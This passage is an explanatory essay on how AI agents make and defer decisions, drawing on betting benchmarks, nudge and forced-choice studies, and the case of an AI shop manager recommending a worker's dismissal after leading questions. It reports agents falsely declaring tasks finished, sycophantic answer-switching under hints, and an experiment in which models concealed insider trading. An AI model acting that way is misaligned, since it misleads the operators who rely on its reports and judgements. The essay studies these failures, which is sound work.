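No published study appears to focus on deferred bets, in which an agent can bet now or return to the same bet later. The closest existing measures are how often agents decline to bet, how much they stake, and how long they keep a losing position.

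Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each assistant searched the web, gave a probability for each outcome and chose how much of a virtual $100 to bet. The average stakes below are calculated from the reported totals.

| Assistant | Bets placed | Average stake | Return on money staked |
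|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | +10.3% |

ChatGPT declined nearly half the bets, and Grok declined none. The assistants agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches, so the difference in how many bets they placed reflects their attitudes to betting more than their forecasts.

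Declining to bet was reasonable, because none of the four assistants produced better probabilities than the betting market. The bookmakers' odds also included a margin of about 5%, so an assistant with no extra information should expect to lose. In this tournament, favourites won more often than their odds implied, and a bettor who put $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the assistants. ChatGPT's caution therefore cost it money, but it could well have saved money in a tournament with more upsets.

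Claude kept its bets small but was not timid in general. It bet against the market favourite 58% of the time and tended to stake more when it was less confident.

Declining a bet is also different from delaying it. The prompt asked for a decision before each match kicked off, so no assistant could keep putting off the decision. A test of deferral would need bets that stay open for weeks and an agent that nobody reminds to decide.

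To judge whether a stake is too small, bettors often use the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of a bankroll that maximises long-run growth. If a winning bet pays *r* times the stake and has a probability *p* of winning, the share is

(*r* × *p* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*.

At even odds (*r* = 1), a bettor with a 55% chance of winning should stake 10% of the bankroll. With a 50% chance, the right stake is zero. Many bettors stake less than the Kelly formula suggests because their probabilities are only estimates. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market system in which software stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, or 2.5% of the bankroll in the 55% example, so a small stake in such a system isn't evidence that the model is overly cautious.

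### A season of betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a long-running duty. Each agent manages a bankroll through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season of 120 matchdays. It receives past results and odds, builds a statistical model to find good bets, and gets new data after every matchday. Five language models each played the season five times.

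All five models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. The benchmark can't show how often agents would choose not to bet, because the rules require at least one bet per matchday. Agents could place a penny bet instead, and one GPT-5.4 agent was justified in doing so for the rest of the season after working out that it had no advantage over the market.

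The failures to maintain the betting system are more relevant to Luna. Grady and colleagues count 7 runs in which the agent never updated its statistical model after the season started, although new results arrived after every matchday. (Elsewhere they say this happened in a majority of runs, perhaps because they include agents that updated only once or twice.) Agents that adapted throughout the season lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never did. Stronger models were also more likely to adapt, so we can't attribute the whole difference to adapting.

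Other agents identified a problem but did not act on it. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly recognised that its statistical model's estimate for a newly promoted team was implausible, but followed it anyway. Agents were threatened with a ban if they departed from a rules-based strategy, which partly explains this. In 7 runs, an agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. In 8 runs, an agent declared the task finished before the season ended, and one Kimi K2.5 agent wrote six "final" summaries.

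The rules required a bet on every matchday but not an updated model. In Luna's shop, too, some tasks were triggered by something, while the agent had to remember others. But some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than neglect, since building a good betting model is hard, unlike counting late arrivals.

### Losing positions and failing projects

Selling an investment at a loss resembles dismissing somebody the agent hired, because both mean giving up on an earlier choice. Human investors tend to sell winners too early and keep losers too long, which economists call the disposition effect. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds the same pattern in language-model agents trading in an experimental market. The pattern persisted after the researchers accounted for what the agents expected prices to do, so optimism about the losing assets doesn't fully explain it.

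Live trading data seems to show the opposite, but it is weak evidence of what agents would do if they had to decide on each sale. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), all four agents closed losing trades faster than winning ones. Much of this was due to preset stop orders, which sell automatically once a loss reaches a chosen size.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) also attributes more of the results to the surrounding software than to the models. Over six months and two live trading systems, a simple rule with one preset exit for losses and another for gains did better than every approach that let an agent decide when to exit. The study can't show whether the agents sold too late or too early, only that their timing was worse than the rule's.

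Psychologists have studied a related tendency called escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a failing project because they chose it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials on one OpenAI model, o4-mini. In the first study, the model played a finance executive splitting $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment.

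When the division that received the earlier investment had done badly, the model gave that division an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment, by contrast, gave failing divisions the most money when they had made the first choice themselves. In a second study, the model acted as an adviser and never backed a vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division.

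Two other set-ups reversed the result. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the last study, the prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was getting divorced and paying a child's college fees. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

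The last result is weak evidence of a bias, because the prompt gave the character personal reasons to favour the division, and a model playing the role well might act on them. The first study is closer to Luna's position, as Luna alone had chosen to hire the worker, and it doesn't support the idea that Luna kept the worker to justify that choice. But Barkett and colleagues asked for a decision in every trial, and Luna went along with dismissal once someone asked.

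### When waiting pays more

In the marshmallow task from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, delay is the right choice. Waiting through all 20 steps earns 2, while claiming early earns only 1, and waiting carries no penalty or risk of losing the reward. Claiming early would make sense only if the agent thought it had less than a 50% chance of receiving the larger reward.

Eight mostly small or older models produced 84,540 runs. The prompts varied whether the agent could see what others were doing, whether it had to question itself before choosing, and whether it played a character, such as a child who craved marshmallows. Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs (16.6%, although the paper gives 17.6%). About 6% claimed at the very start.

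Agents that quit early gave different reasons from those that quit late. Of those that quit in the first few steps, 42.6% cited impulse or craving. Of those that quit near the end, only 16.0% did, while 42.4% weighed costs and benefits and 19.7% mentioned fatigue or boredom. A model doesn't get tired over 20 short messages, so these reasons probably imitate human explanations. The characters in some of the prompts encouraged this.

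The agents waited to the end in more than four-fifths of runs, but this doesn't show that they tend to delay in general. They may have followed the rewards, or kept repeating "I wait" because they had said it before. A version in which the reward shrank with every step would separate these explanations, because an agent that followed the rewards would claim immediately, while one that tended to repeat itself would keep waiting after its first delay.

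### Single requests and standing duties

The results look less contradictory if we sort them by how long the task lasts and whether anyone asks for the decision.

| Test | Length | What prompts the decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | One task | A user's request | Acting despite a risk |
| *AgentAbstain* | One task | A user's request | Acting when it should decline |
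| Pochampally, unrequested actions | One decision | A proposal that goes beyond the user's request | Holding back where people would often act |
| *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* | 20 steps | A choice at every step | Claiming the reward too early |
| Grady and colleagues, betting | 120 matchdays | A required bet every matchday | Betting badly or too much |
| Grady and colleagues, upkeep | 120 matchdays | Nothing | Leaving the work undone |

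When someone has asked for an action, agents mostly err by acting too hastily. They fail to act in cases where nobody has asked them to. Both errors could come from a tendency to go along with whoever is writing, since a model with that tendency does what a message asks and nothing more. Such a model could make both errors without being reluctant to harm anyone.

The evidence for this explanation is still thin. The tests of unrequested acts come from a single benchmark, and its scenarios present the action to the model, whereas Luna had to think of a warning by itself. Only one test in the table resembles a long job, and there, neglecting the betting model harms only its owner. *PM-Bench*, which spreads postponed tasks over a simulated week, is closer to a standing duty but involves only everyday activities.

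So none of these experiments measures how long an agent would leave a severe decision unmade over several months. To measure this, researchers would have to give an agent a lateness rule that ends in dismissal, let a worker's lateness build up among hundreds of ordinary messages, and never mention the rule again.

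## How reminders, new facts and demands for an answer change the choice

Operators rarely leave an agent alone for as long as such an experiment would. They ask about the problem, and the agent then decides. The agent might have given the same answer no matter who asked, or the wording of the question might have produced that answer.

One way to check whether an agent stands by a decision is to ask again in different words. Suppose a café's manager agent recommends dismissing a worker after the owner asks, "Is she really the right fit?" The owner could give a fresh copy of the agent the same case and ask, "Doesn't she deserve another chance?", then ask a third copy simply what should happen. If all three recommend dismissal, the agent stands by the decision. If the answer follows the hint each time, the wording of the question produced it. The rule and the facts have to stay the same, because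 an agent should be willing to change its mind when those change.

### Reminders

A policy reminder restores a rule that the agent had lost, so it can justify only what the rule calls for. A reminded agent should therefore act as agents do when they have had the rule in their context window all along. If those agents would respond to the worker's record with a written warning but the reminded agent goes straight to dismissal, the reminder has had an effect beyond restoring the rule.

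That can happen because a reminder also draws attention to a subject. An owner who asks an agent to reread the lateness policy probably thinks somebody has been late too often, and the agent can infer this. Researchers could check for this effect by asking some agents to reread the whole handbook instead. If those agents dealt with the lateness just as readily, the rule itself would explain the change.

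A direct test of reminders would restate a policy to some agents late in a long task and compare their compliance with that of agents that received no reminder. The experiments described so far support only parts of the case for reminders. Pochampally's models almost always followed a written policy that settled whether they could act, but the small models in *Empty Commitments* often ignored a direct instruction to use their scheduler.

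Shopping experiments also suggest that a clear instruction in the context window can outweigh much of what surrounds it. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 models in a realistic online shop, varying prices, ratings and the way the shop presented its products. The models treated a preference stated by the user, such as a tight budget, almost like a hard rule.

Unlike a shopping agent, a manager agent may already have weeks of friendly replies to the late worker in its context window when it receives its reminder. The model may continue in the same tone, which would make the reminder less likely to work.

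Treating an instruction as a hard rule can also be a mistake. In Mint's version, the San Francisco handbook left the manager some discretion over warnings. An agent that applied the penalty automatically after a reminder would comply more often but manage its workers worse. A fair test would therefore include workers with good excuses and count unnecessary warnings as well as missing ones.

Once an agent has reread the rule and proposed a penalty, asking it to reread the rule again adds nothing new to the case. If it then proposes a harsher penalty, it is responding to pressure, unless it misread the rule the first time.

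### New facts

A new fact can justify reversing a decision. In the earlier worked example, learning that the café worker had ignored a warning made dismissal a better choice than waiting another month.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know about the warning until the owner mentions it. It could recommend a warning in the morning and, after learning of the earlier one, dismissal in the afternoon without being inconsistent. Before recommending dismissal, it should ask when the owner gave the warning and what has happened since, because a worker warned only yesterday has had almost no time to respond.

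*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, PNAS, June 2026) tested whether models make good use of better information. The study adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize with a known value. The cells show how many of each prize a basket contains, but they start out hidden, and the player usually loses 2 points for each one revealed. The player then chooses a basket and earns the total value of its prizes, minus the points lost revealing cells. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11, a basket with eight As and four Bs is worth 196 points.

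In one version, players always saw six cells for free, but the usefulness of those cells varied. Sometimes all six were random, and sometimes three were random and three had unusually high or low values. In the most helpful condition, a mathematical model of how people search chose three of the cells to improve the player's decision as much as possible.

| Player | Random cells | Extreme values | Most useful cells |
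|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 167 | 168 | 173 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 |

All of these players earned more on average in the table as the information improved. GPT-4o Mini, a weaker model, stayed between about 130 and 138 points throughout. These results give some reason to take a stronger model's change of mind seriously when it follows a relevant fact.

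Irrelevant facts can change a model's decision too. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as personal assistants and decide whether a user should accept money in return for some inconvenience. For each model, they estimated the payment at which it accepted half the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the payment for an extra hour's wait was €11.09 when the prompt left out the user's sex, €8.87 when the user was female and €8.57 when the user was male. Including the user's sex therefore made more difference than whether the user was male or female.

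One of the six models, Llama 3.3, was unaffected, and all six are older than the models that ran the San Francisco shop. Still, an operator who adds an irrelevant personal detail about a worker can't assume that the agent will ignore it.

### Demands for an answer

A forced-decision prompt adds no rule or fact and only rules out waiting, but it may still change which of the remaining options the agent prefers. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson, in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), showed that removing the option to choose neither product also shifts consumers' relative preferences among the products.

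Suppose a shop offers 100 customers a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive camera. Thirty buy the cheap one, 20 the mid-priced one and 20 the expensive one, and 30 buy nothing. If those 30 had to buy a camera and split in the same proportions as the other 70, the totals would be about 43, 29 and 29, and the cheap camera would still sell best. But people who are unsure what they want often choose a compromise. If 20 of the 30 bought the mid-priced camera and five bought each of the others, the totals would be 35, 40 and 25. The mid-priced camera would then sell best, although half of its buyers would have preferred to buy nothing.

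These figures are invented, but they show how a demand for an answer can create a preference. A manager agent that had to choose between keeping a worker, giving her a final warning and dismissing her might pick the warning mainly because it is the middle option.

Models also behave differently when they have to choose. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models, now several generations old, the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 political statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option.

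When the prompt listed the four answers but didn't insist on one, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one only 75.8% of the time. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 presented arguments for both sides and 6 refused outright.

Röttger and colleagues then made the demand progressively more forceful, ending with a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. More pressure did not reliably produce more decisions. The two versions of GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time under these demands, while the two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned dire consequences.

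The answers also depended on small changes in wording. One version of GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, this model gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, observers shouldn't infer its values from the side it takes.

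*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) accepts that forcing models to choose is a valid concern but disputes the comparison to a spinning arrow. It reports that results pointed in a similar direction across repeated tests, different models and different questionnaires. This is compatible with what Röttger and colleagues found. When they paraphrased questions for two models, both always landed in the same quarter of the political compass, but their positions within it moved a long way.

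A stable leaning may not be enough for a decision about somebody's job. In a close case, an agent that consistently leans towards leniency could still recommend dismissal under one wording and a final warning under another.

An earlier study inferred models' values by making them choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also allowed the model to answer that it was indifferent, and the earlier study's main findings did not hold up. At least some of the models' apparent preferences had therefore come from requiring them to choose.

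Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but both significantly changed the answers of all five models. The shifts were often larger than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the survey data.

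The prompts in *Cash or Comfort?* required models to answer only "Yes" or "No". For any one wording, most models declined offers below a certain price and accepted those above it. But when Cedro and colleagues rewrote the request so that the user asked in the first person, the price at which Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted an hour's wait rose from €0.20 to €1.19, and GPT-4o's fell from €5.32 to €2.49. An operator who asks the same question five times and gets the same answer has therefore learnt little about whether the agent would give that answer if the question were reworded.

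Some models also turned down €1,000 for waiting no time at all. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. A sensible assistant might have asked what the catch was, but the format didn't allow it.

### Leading questions and other hints

Cherep and colleagues added nudges to other versions of their game. Nudges are features of how a choice looks that steer the player without ruling out any option. They compared 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with people who had played the same game.

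The default nudge offered the player the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, to accept or decline at the start. A suggestion pointed to a random basket and revealed one of its best cells, either before the player had chosen or after a first choice. Highlighting made it cheaper to reveal cells in one random row.

| Response | People | Models furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
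| Took the default basket | 88% | 100% for four models |
| Took a basket suggested at the start | 35% | Significantly more often for eight models |
| Switched to a basket suggested after a first choice | 25% | 42% to 77% for many models, but 7% for o3 Mini |
| Looked first at a highlighted row that was not the best | 57% | 83% to 100% for eight models |

Accepting the default was often sensible. People chose the same basket 51% of the time when the game didn't offer it as the default, and offering it raised their average earnings from 161 to 175 points. Nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points with the default available. The suggestions are a better test of whether models simply follow a hint, because the suggested basket was random. The free cell gave players some reason to consider that basket, but not enough to justify choosing it most of the time.

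Telling the models to reason step by step, or showing them games that people had played, made their search for information more like people's in some ways, but they were still oversensitive to nudges. Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, and o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of the four measures in the table.

That improvement depended on how much reasoning the model did. At its lowest setting, GPT-5 accepted 99% of the defaults and 64% of the early suggestions. In the default game, it cost nearly 30 times as much to run one setting higher, and more than 100 times as much two settings higher. Even a model that behaved like people would take some bad advice, since people accepted more than a third of the random early suggestions.

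The test in which a suggestion arrives after a first choice is the most like an employer questioning an agent's recommendation. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that models switched to the suggested basket even when it was worse than their first choice. The researchers suspected that sycophancy was one cause. The PNAS version distinguishes more carefully between sycophancy and the effect of the suggestions, because sycophancy is a response to a user's opinion and these hints came from the game. An employer's doubts express an opinion and come from someone with authority, so the game may understate their effect.

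When an employer asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, an agent may still be right to change its answer, because it may find a mistake when it checks. So counting reversals alone would be a poor way to measure whether it gives in too easily. Researchers need cases with a known right answer, so they can see whether an agent that is questioned abandons correct answers as readily as wrong ones.

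The most recent evidence on hints comes from Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They ran 3,600 agents, using six models newer than most of those in the PNAS study. Each agent used a simulated online supermarket to buy food for a meal with the user's friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories.

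For some agents, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. For others, a label marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Each product was favoured in this way half the time, so agents that ignored these hints would have chosen the favoured product about 50% of the time. The table shows how often agents chose it, with the models' reasoning switched off or set to high.

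| Hint | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label for customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made the agents less likely to accept a product that the shop had preselected but slightly more likely to choose one labelled as liked by other customers. Some models changed much more than the average. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, while GPT-5.4-mini chose the labelled product 99% of the time, up from 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time, with or without reasoning.

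The user had expressed no preference between the products, and other customers' satisfaction is a reasonable way to choose between two jars of sauce, so the agents weren't necessarily making a mistake. The result matters for leading questions because an employer's hint is also information about what other people think. An agent that reasons for longer may treat the hint as evidence and follow it more closely. Halimeh and colleagues cite earlier research that found more sycophancy in larger models and in those with more training on human preferences, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more independent.

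In Luna's case, the request to find the handbook could justify the warning that the policy provided for. News of the earlier talks could justify going further, because Luna had proposed a milder response on the grounds that no formal step was on file. The question about whether the worker was the right fit added no rule or fact, and Petersson accepted that it signalled the answer he wanted. If the news and the question arrived together, as seems likely, it's impossible to tell from the exchange whether Luna would have recommended dismissal on the news alone. In IBTimes UK's version, Andon Labs asked Luna to think more carefully about the worker's suitability. The same problem remains, because a model may still be swayed by a hint about what people want even when it thinks more.

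### Asking for a decision without suggesting one

Removing every hint from a prompt is probably impossible. Cherep told PsyPost, as Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports, that developers may be able to detect and remove deliberate attacks on agents, but "nudges will always exist". An operator can still avoid the most obvious ones. For the late café worker, the request might read:

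> Here are our attendance policy, this employee's scheduled and actual start times for the past 60 days, her explanations for any late arrivals, and notes of all earlier conversations about her attendance. Please choose one of these today: a written warning; no action until 1 July; dismissal, if the policy allows it; a final warning with a two-week review; or referral to the owner. Before choosing, give the best reasons for and against each option. After choosing, name the part of the policy you relied on and any missing fact that could change your answer.

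This still demands a decision, because the agent can't reply with silence or a vague promise to monitor the situation. But an agent with a good reason to wait can say so, and the date keeps it from waiting indefinitely. If on 1 July the agent chooses to wait again, the owner should ask what it has learnt since.

The research on forced choice supports including an option to wait. Dhar and Simonson showed that leaving out such an option distorts people's choices, and Khan and colleagues found that adding a neutral option can overturn conclusions about a model's preferences. Neither study shows that the extra option leads to better decisions. Models that readily fall back on neutral answers, as most of those Röttger and colleagues tested did, might also choose it too often.

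The options are deliberately not in order of severity, but any fixed order may influence the answer. Khan and colleagues found that reversing a list changes models' answers, and the MIT Media Lab found that the order of products strongly affects what shopping agents buy. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* also notes that models tend to prefer certain labels, such as "Option A". The owner could list the options without letters or numbers and give the request to several fresh copies of the agent, with the options in different orders. If the recommendation changes with the order, the case is too close for the agent's answer to settle it.

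An agent given the policy and the record doesn't have to remember either, and Pochampally's models applied written policies well, at least for routine permissions. The record has to include on-time shifts and any accepted excuses, because a list of only late arrivals, though accurate, would hint at the answer.

Asking for reasons on both sides has the least evidence behind it. The models in the PNAS study remained sensitive to nudges even when they reasoned step by step. When Cedro and colleagues asked for reasoning before the answer, Mixtral's price for an hour's wait fell from €7.95 to €0.55, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. Reasoning can therefore change a decision without improving it. Neither study asked for arguments for and against each option. The owner could at least check such arguments against the record, even if they don't reveal what led the model to its choice.

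The request also leaves out the owner's opinion, which the owner should keep out of any follow-up until the agent has answered. If the owner learns a new fact, they can add it to the record and send the same request again, without asking whether the agent is sure. None of these experiments involved disciplining a worker or combined all the parts of the request, so an employer who uses it would be trying something new.

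## Whether the decision belongs to the model, the prompter or the employer

Suppose the café owner sends that request, the agent chooses dismissal and the owner signs the letter. The worker might reasonably ask which of them ended her job. Commentators on the San Francisco case have given three answers: Luna, the people who prompted Luna, or the employer. Each has a good argument behind it, partly because they address different questions.

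### The case for each answer

Andon Labs attributes the decision to the model. In its announcement on X, which NDTV reproduces, the company wrote that Luna "decided to part ways with an employee" and that most models would have done the same. According to The Star, it also wrote that the event changed its understanding of AI. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the firing to the AI. The OECD asks readers not to report such entries as its official view.

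Luna did much of what a manager does before a dismissal, reviewing the record, giving reasons and offering an alternative. Human managers, too, often act only after a colleague points out how many times somebody has been late, and we still call the result the manager's decision. The replays on other models also give some support to attributing the decision to the model. Four of the seven models recommended dismissal in every run and GPT-5.6 Terra in none, so if they were all given the same text, the recommendation seems to have depended on the model.

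The claim that most models would have done the same is weaker support for this answer than it seems. The models might agree because the record justified dismissal, or because the wording of the prompts pushed them toward it. Andon Labs would have to replay the case with a question that leans against dismissal to distinguish these explanations, and no report mentions such a replay.

Critics attribute the decision to the prompter. The Next Web puts its account of the exchange under the heading "Luna did not decide this on its own", and LobsterBlog concludes that "the leash was human, not algorithmic". Andon Labs partly concedes this, writing in a passage that Pirate Wires quotes that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach the point of deciding.

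People at Andon Labs chose when to raise the matter, which file Luna should look for, what to tell it and what to ask. Luna had let 17 late arrivals pass, and it first recommended only a verbal warning. It then offered to go further if Andon Labs saw a reason to, which invited its employer to supply the answer. Petersson has accepted that the later question signalled the outcome he wanted. On this reading, Luna's final recommendation repeated the company's own opinion.

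But a question can prompt a decision without determining it. If a café owner who hopes to buy a second oven asks an accountant whether the business can afford one, the answer is still the accountant's, unless different hopes would have changed it. The critics therefore need to show that Luna would have answered a neutral question differently, which they can't do from one exchange.

The third answer is that the decision belongs to the employer, because only the company could end the worker's employment. Luna's recommendation had no effect until people at Andon Labs reviewed it, passed over the milder alternative and carried out the dismissal. In a report on the unattended shop, quoted by Mint, Luna called the worker's departure "the separation already greenlit", which fits this account because it implies that somebody had approved it by then.

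It is less clear how much the review added. The company that approved the recommendation had also asked the leading question, so it was unlikely to reject an answer it had hinted at. Petersson described the company's role as looking only for illegal or unethical decisions, which does not require asking whether dismissal is the best choice. However, his remark that a human would have acted much earlier suggests that the company had formed its own view of the case.

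### Cause, judgement and answerability

These answers conflict less once we separate what caused the dismissal, whose judgement it expresses and who must answer for it.

Suppose the café owner tells the agent that a worker has taken money from the till. The owner is mistaken, but the agent can't check, and the café's rules require dismissal for theft. The agent recommends dismissal, and the owner dismisses her. The false statement caused the dismissal, since the worker would otherwise have kept her job. The recommendation was still the agent's judgement, and a reasonable one given what it had read, but it is the owner who must answer to the worker.

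The prompter and the model can both be causes of Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker, because the cause we identify depends on what we compare the outcome with. Luna recommended a penalty that day, instead of excusing the worker again, because Andon Labs asked it to look for the handbook. It moved from a verbal warning to dismissal because of the news of earlier talks, the leading question or both. GPT-5.6 Terra did not recommend dismissal, and that difference is probably due to the models.

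A recommendation expresses an agent's judgement to the extent that it follows from the rule and the facts, and would stay the same if the asker seemed to want something else. The same test applies to people. If the reviewers at Andon Labs had already concluded that the worker should be dismissed, the dismissal expressed their judgement whatever Luna wrote. It could also have expressed Luna's, just as two doctors can reach the same diagnosis.

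### Later reports and earlier choices

Asking Luna when and why it decided would prove little about whose judgement it was, for a reason Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The paper is about claims that language models deceive people, but one error it describes, "deferred commitment", applies to any choice. This is the error of treating a model's later report of a choice, or its later explanation, as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed.

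Once a language model has been trained, the text so far determines its internal state, which determines how likely each possible next word is. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reaches this point has the same text and therefore the same state, so one run can't have chosen 7 while another has chosen 3. The model produces a number only after the user asks for it, because that question adds new text.

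Shkolnikov tested this on two openly published models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When prompted to choose one of ten options secretly, the models later gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt specified the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The models could therefore keep a secret choice only if the text already contained one.

The same pattern appeared in explanations. After a model picked an option at random and the choice became part of the text, its later explanations supported that option. When the prompt had already given a reason, the model repeated it. A reader therefore can't tell from a fluent explanation alone whether the reason came before the choice or the model made it up afterwards.

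Suppose Andon Labs had asked Luna when it first concluded that the worker had to go, and Luna had named the Sunday when the shop opened 68 minutes late. That answer would not show that Luna had reached the conclusion by then unless it had written something to that effect at the time. The same caution applies to claims that Luna wanted to dismiss the worker all along and needed permission, or that it never believed in the dismissal and only complied. Evidence of an earlier choice would have to come from earlier text, such as a draft warning or a note to review the worker's position. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued warnings for months before Andon Labs stepped in, which would be such evidence, but Luna's statement that no formal step was on file contradicts that report.

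The recommendation may also be less representative than it looks. The software around a model usually picks each word partly at random, so the answer may not be the one the model gave the highest probability. In a second test, Shkolnikov asked factual questions about a log that the models could see. When the software's settings allowed the false answer to be picked, about one in five sampled replies was false, including some where the model favoured the true answer. From a single transcript, we can't know whether Luna would have recommended dismissal in nine out of ten repetitions of the exchange or in two.

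Another of Shkolnikov's experiments compared giving a model reasons with also giving it the answer. The model played a trading system that had profited from inside information. Some prompts gave it the goal of keeping the gains and warned that an honest report would forfeit them. Others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Naming the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. By analogy, a model that accepts a conclusion someone suggests might not have reached it from the facts alone. However, lying about a trade is very different from dismissing a worker, and a question about fit is less explicit than an instruction.

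Shkolnikov also holds that a model acts on its own account only when its behaviour comes from an objective of its own. He argues that no experiment on deception has established this, because prompts, training data and the harness can already explain what the models did. Luna would fail this demanding test too, because Andon Labs gave it the goal of making a profit.

That standard seems too strict for deciding whose judgement a recommendation expresses. Employees also work towards goals their employers set, but we still distinguish an employee who weighs the evidence from one who guesses what the boss wants to hear. Knowing what the recommendation depends on is enough to make that distinction.

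### The belief-action gap

Researchers can also look at which choice a model leans toward before it writes any reasons. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, in a simple text maze. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down.

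The belief-action gap is how much worse the chosen move is than the best move available, judged by the model's own apparent beliefs and values. To estimate the beliefs, the researchers trained classifiers to read the model's position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They estimated the values by working backwards from the moves it made. For a chosen move *a*, the gap is

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)],

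where *g* is the value of the position a move leads to, and E averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. In an invented example from the paper, the model moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. The best single move is up, at 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. If the model had known its exact position, it could have expected 5.34. The remaining difference of 1.39 is the cost of uncertainty and isn't part of the gap.

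Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues also describe three decisions in which the model moved into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked whether that direction was blocked. This resembles an agent that can recite its attendance policy but still excuses a worker who has broken it. But the researchers asked about the wall separately, and they note that this may bring out information the model had not used when it moved. Shkolnikov gives a similar warning about later reports.

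A smaller result in the same paper comes closer than the gap to measuring how far a prompt tilts a choice. Before the model had written any reasoning, it gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 34%, compared with 25% if it had no preference among the four moves. The figure was 66% when the eventual move was to the right, but 14% when it was up or down. The model therefore seems to have started with a preference for moving right, which its reasoning often had to overcome.

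The prompt alone doesn't explain even this early lean. The prompt contained the maze and the instructions, but gpt-oss-20b turned them into a lean towards moving right, and another model might have leaned left. The same would be true of a manager agent that leaned towards dismissal as soon as it read a worker's record.

Researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning asserting that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that choice every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. An employer's hint might likewise have more effect when the decision is close. However, the inserted sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, which may influence it more than a message from someone else.

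### An experiment with three additions

To find out which of Andon Labs' messages mattered, researchers would have to send them to fresh copies of an agent in every combination. Take the late café worker again. Every copy receives the same record of her shifts, and some also receive one or more of these additions:

- R, a reminder to reread the attendance policy, which allows dismissal only after a formal warning.
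- F, the fact that the owner has already given her a formal warning.
- Q, the leading question "Is she really the right fit?"

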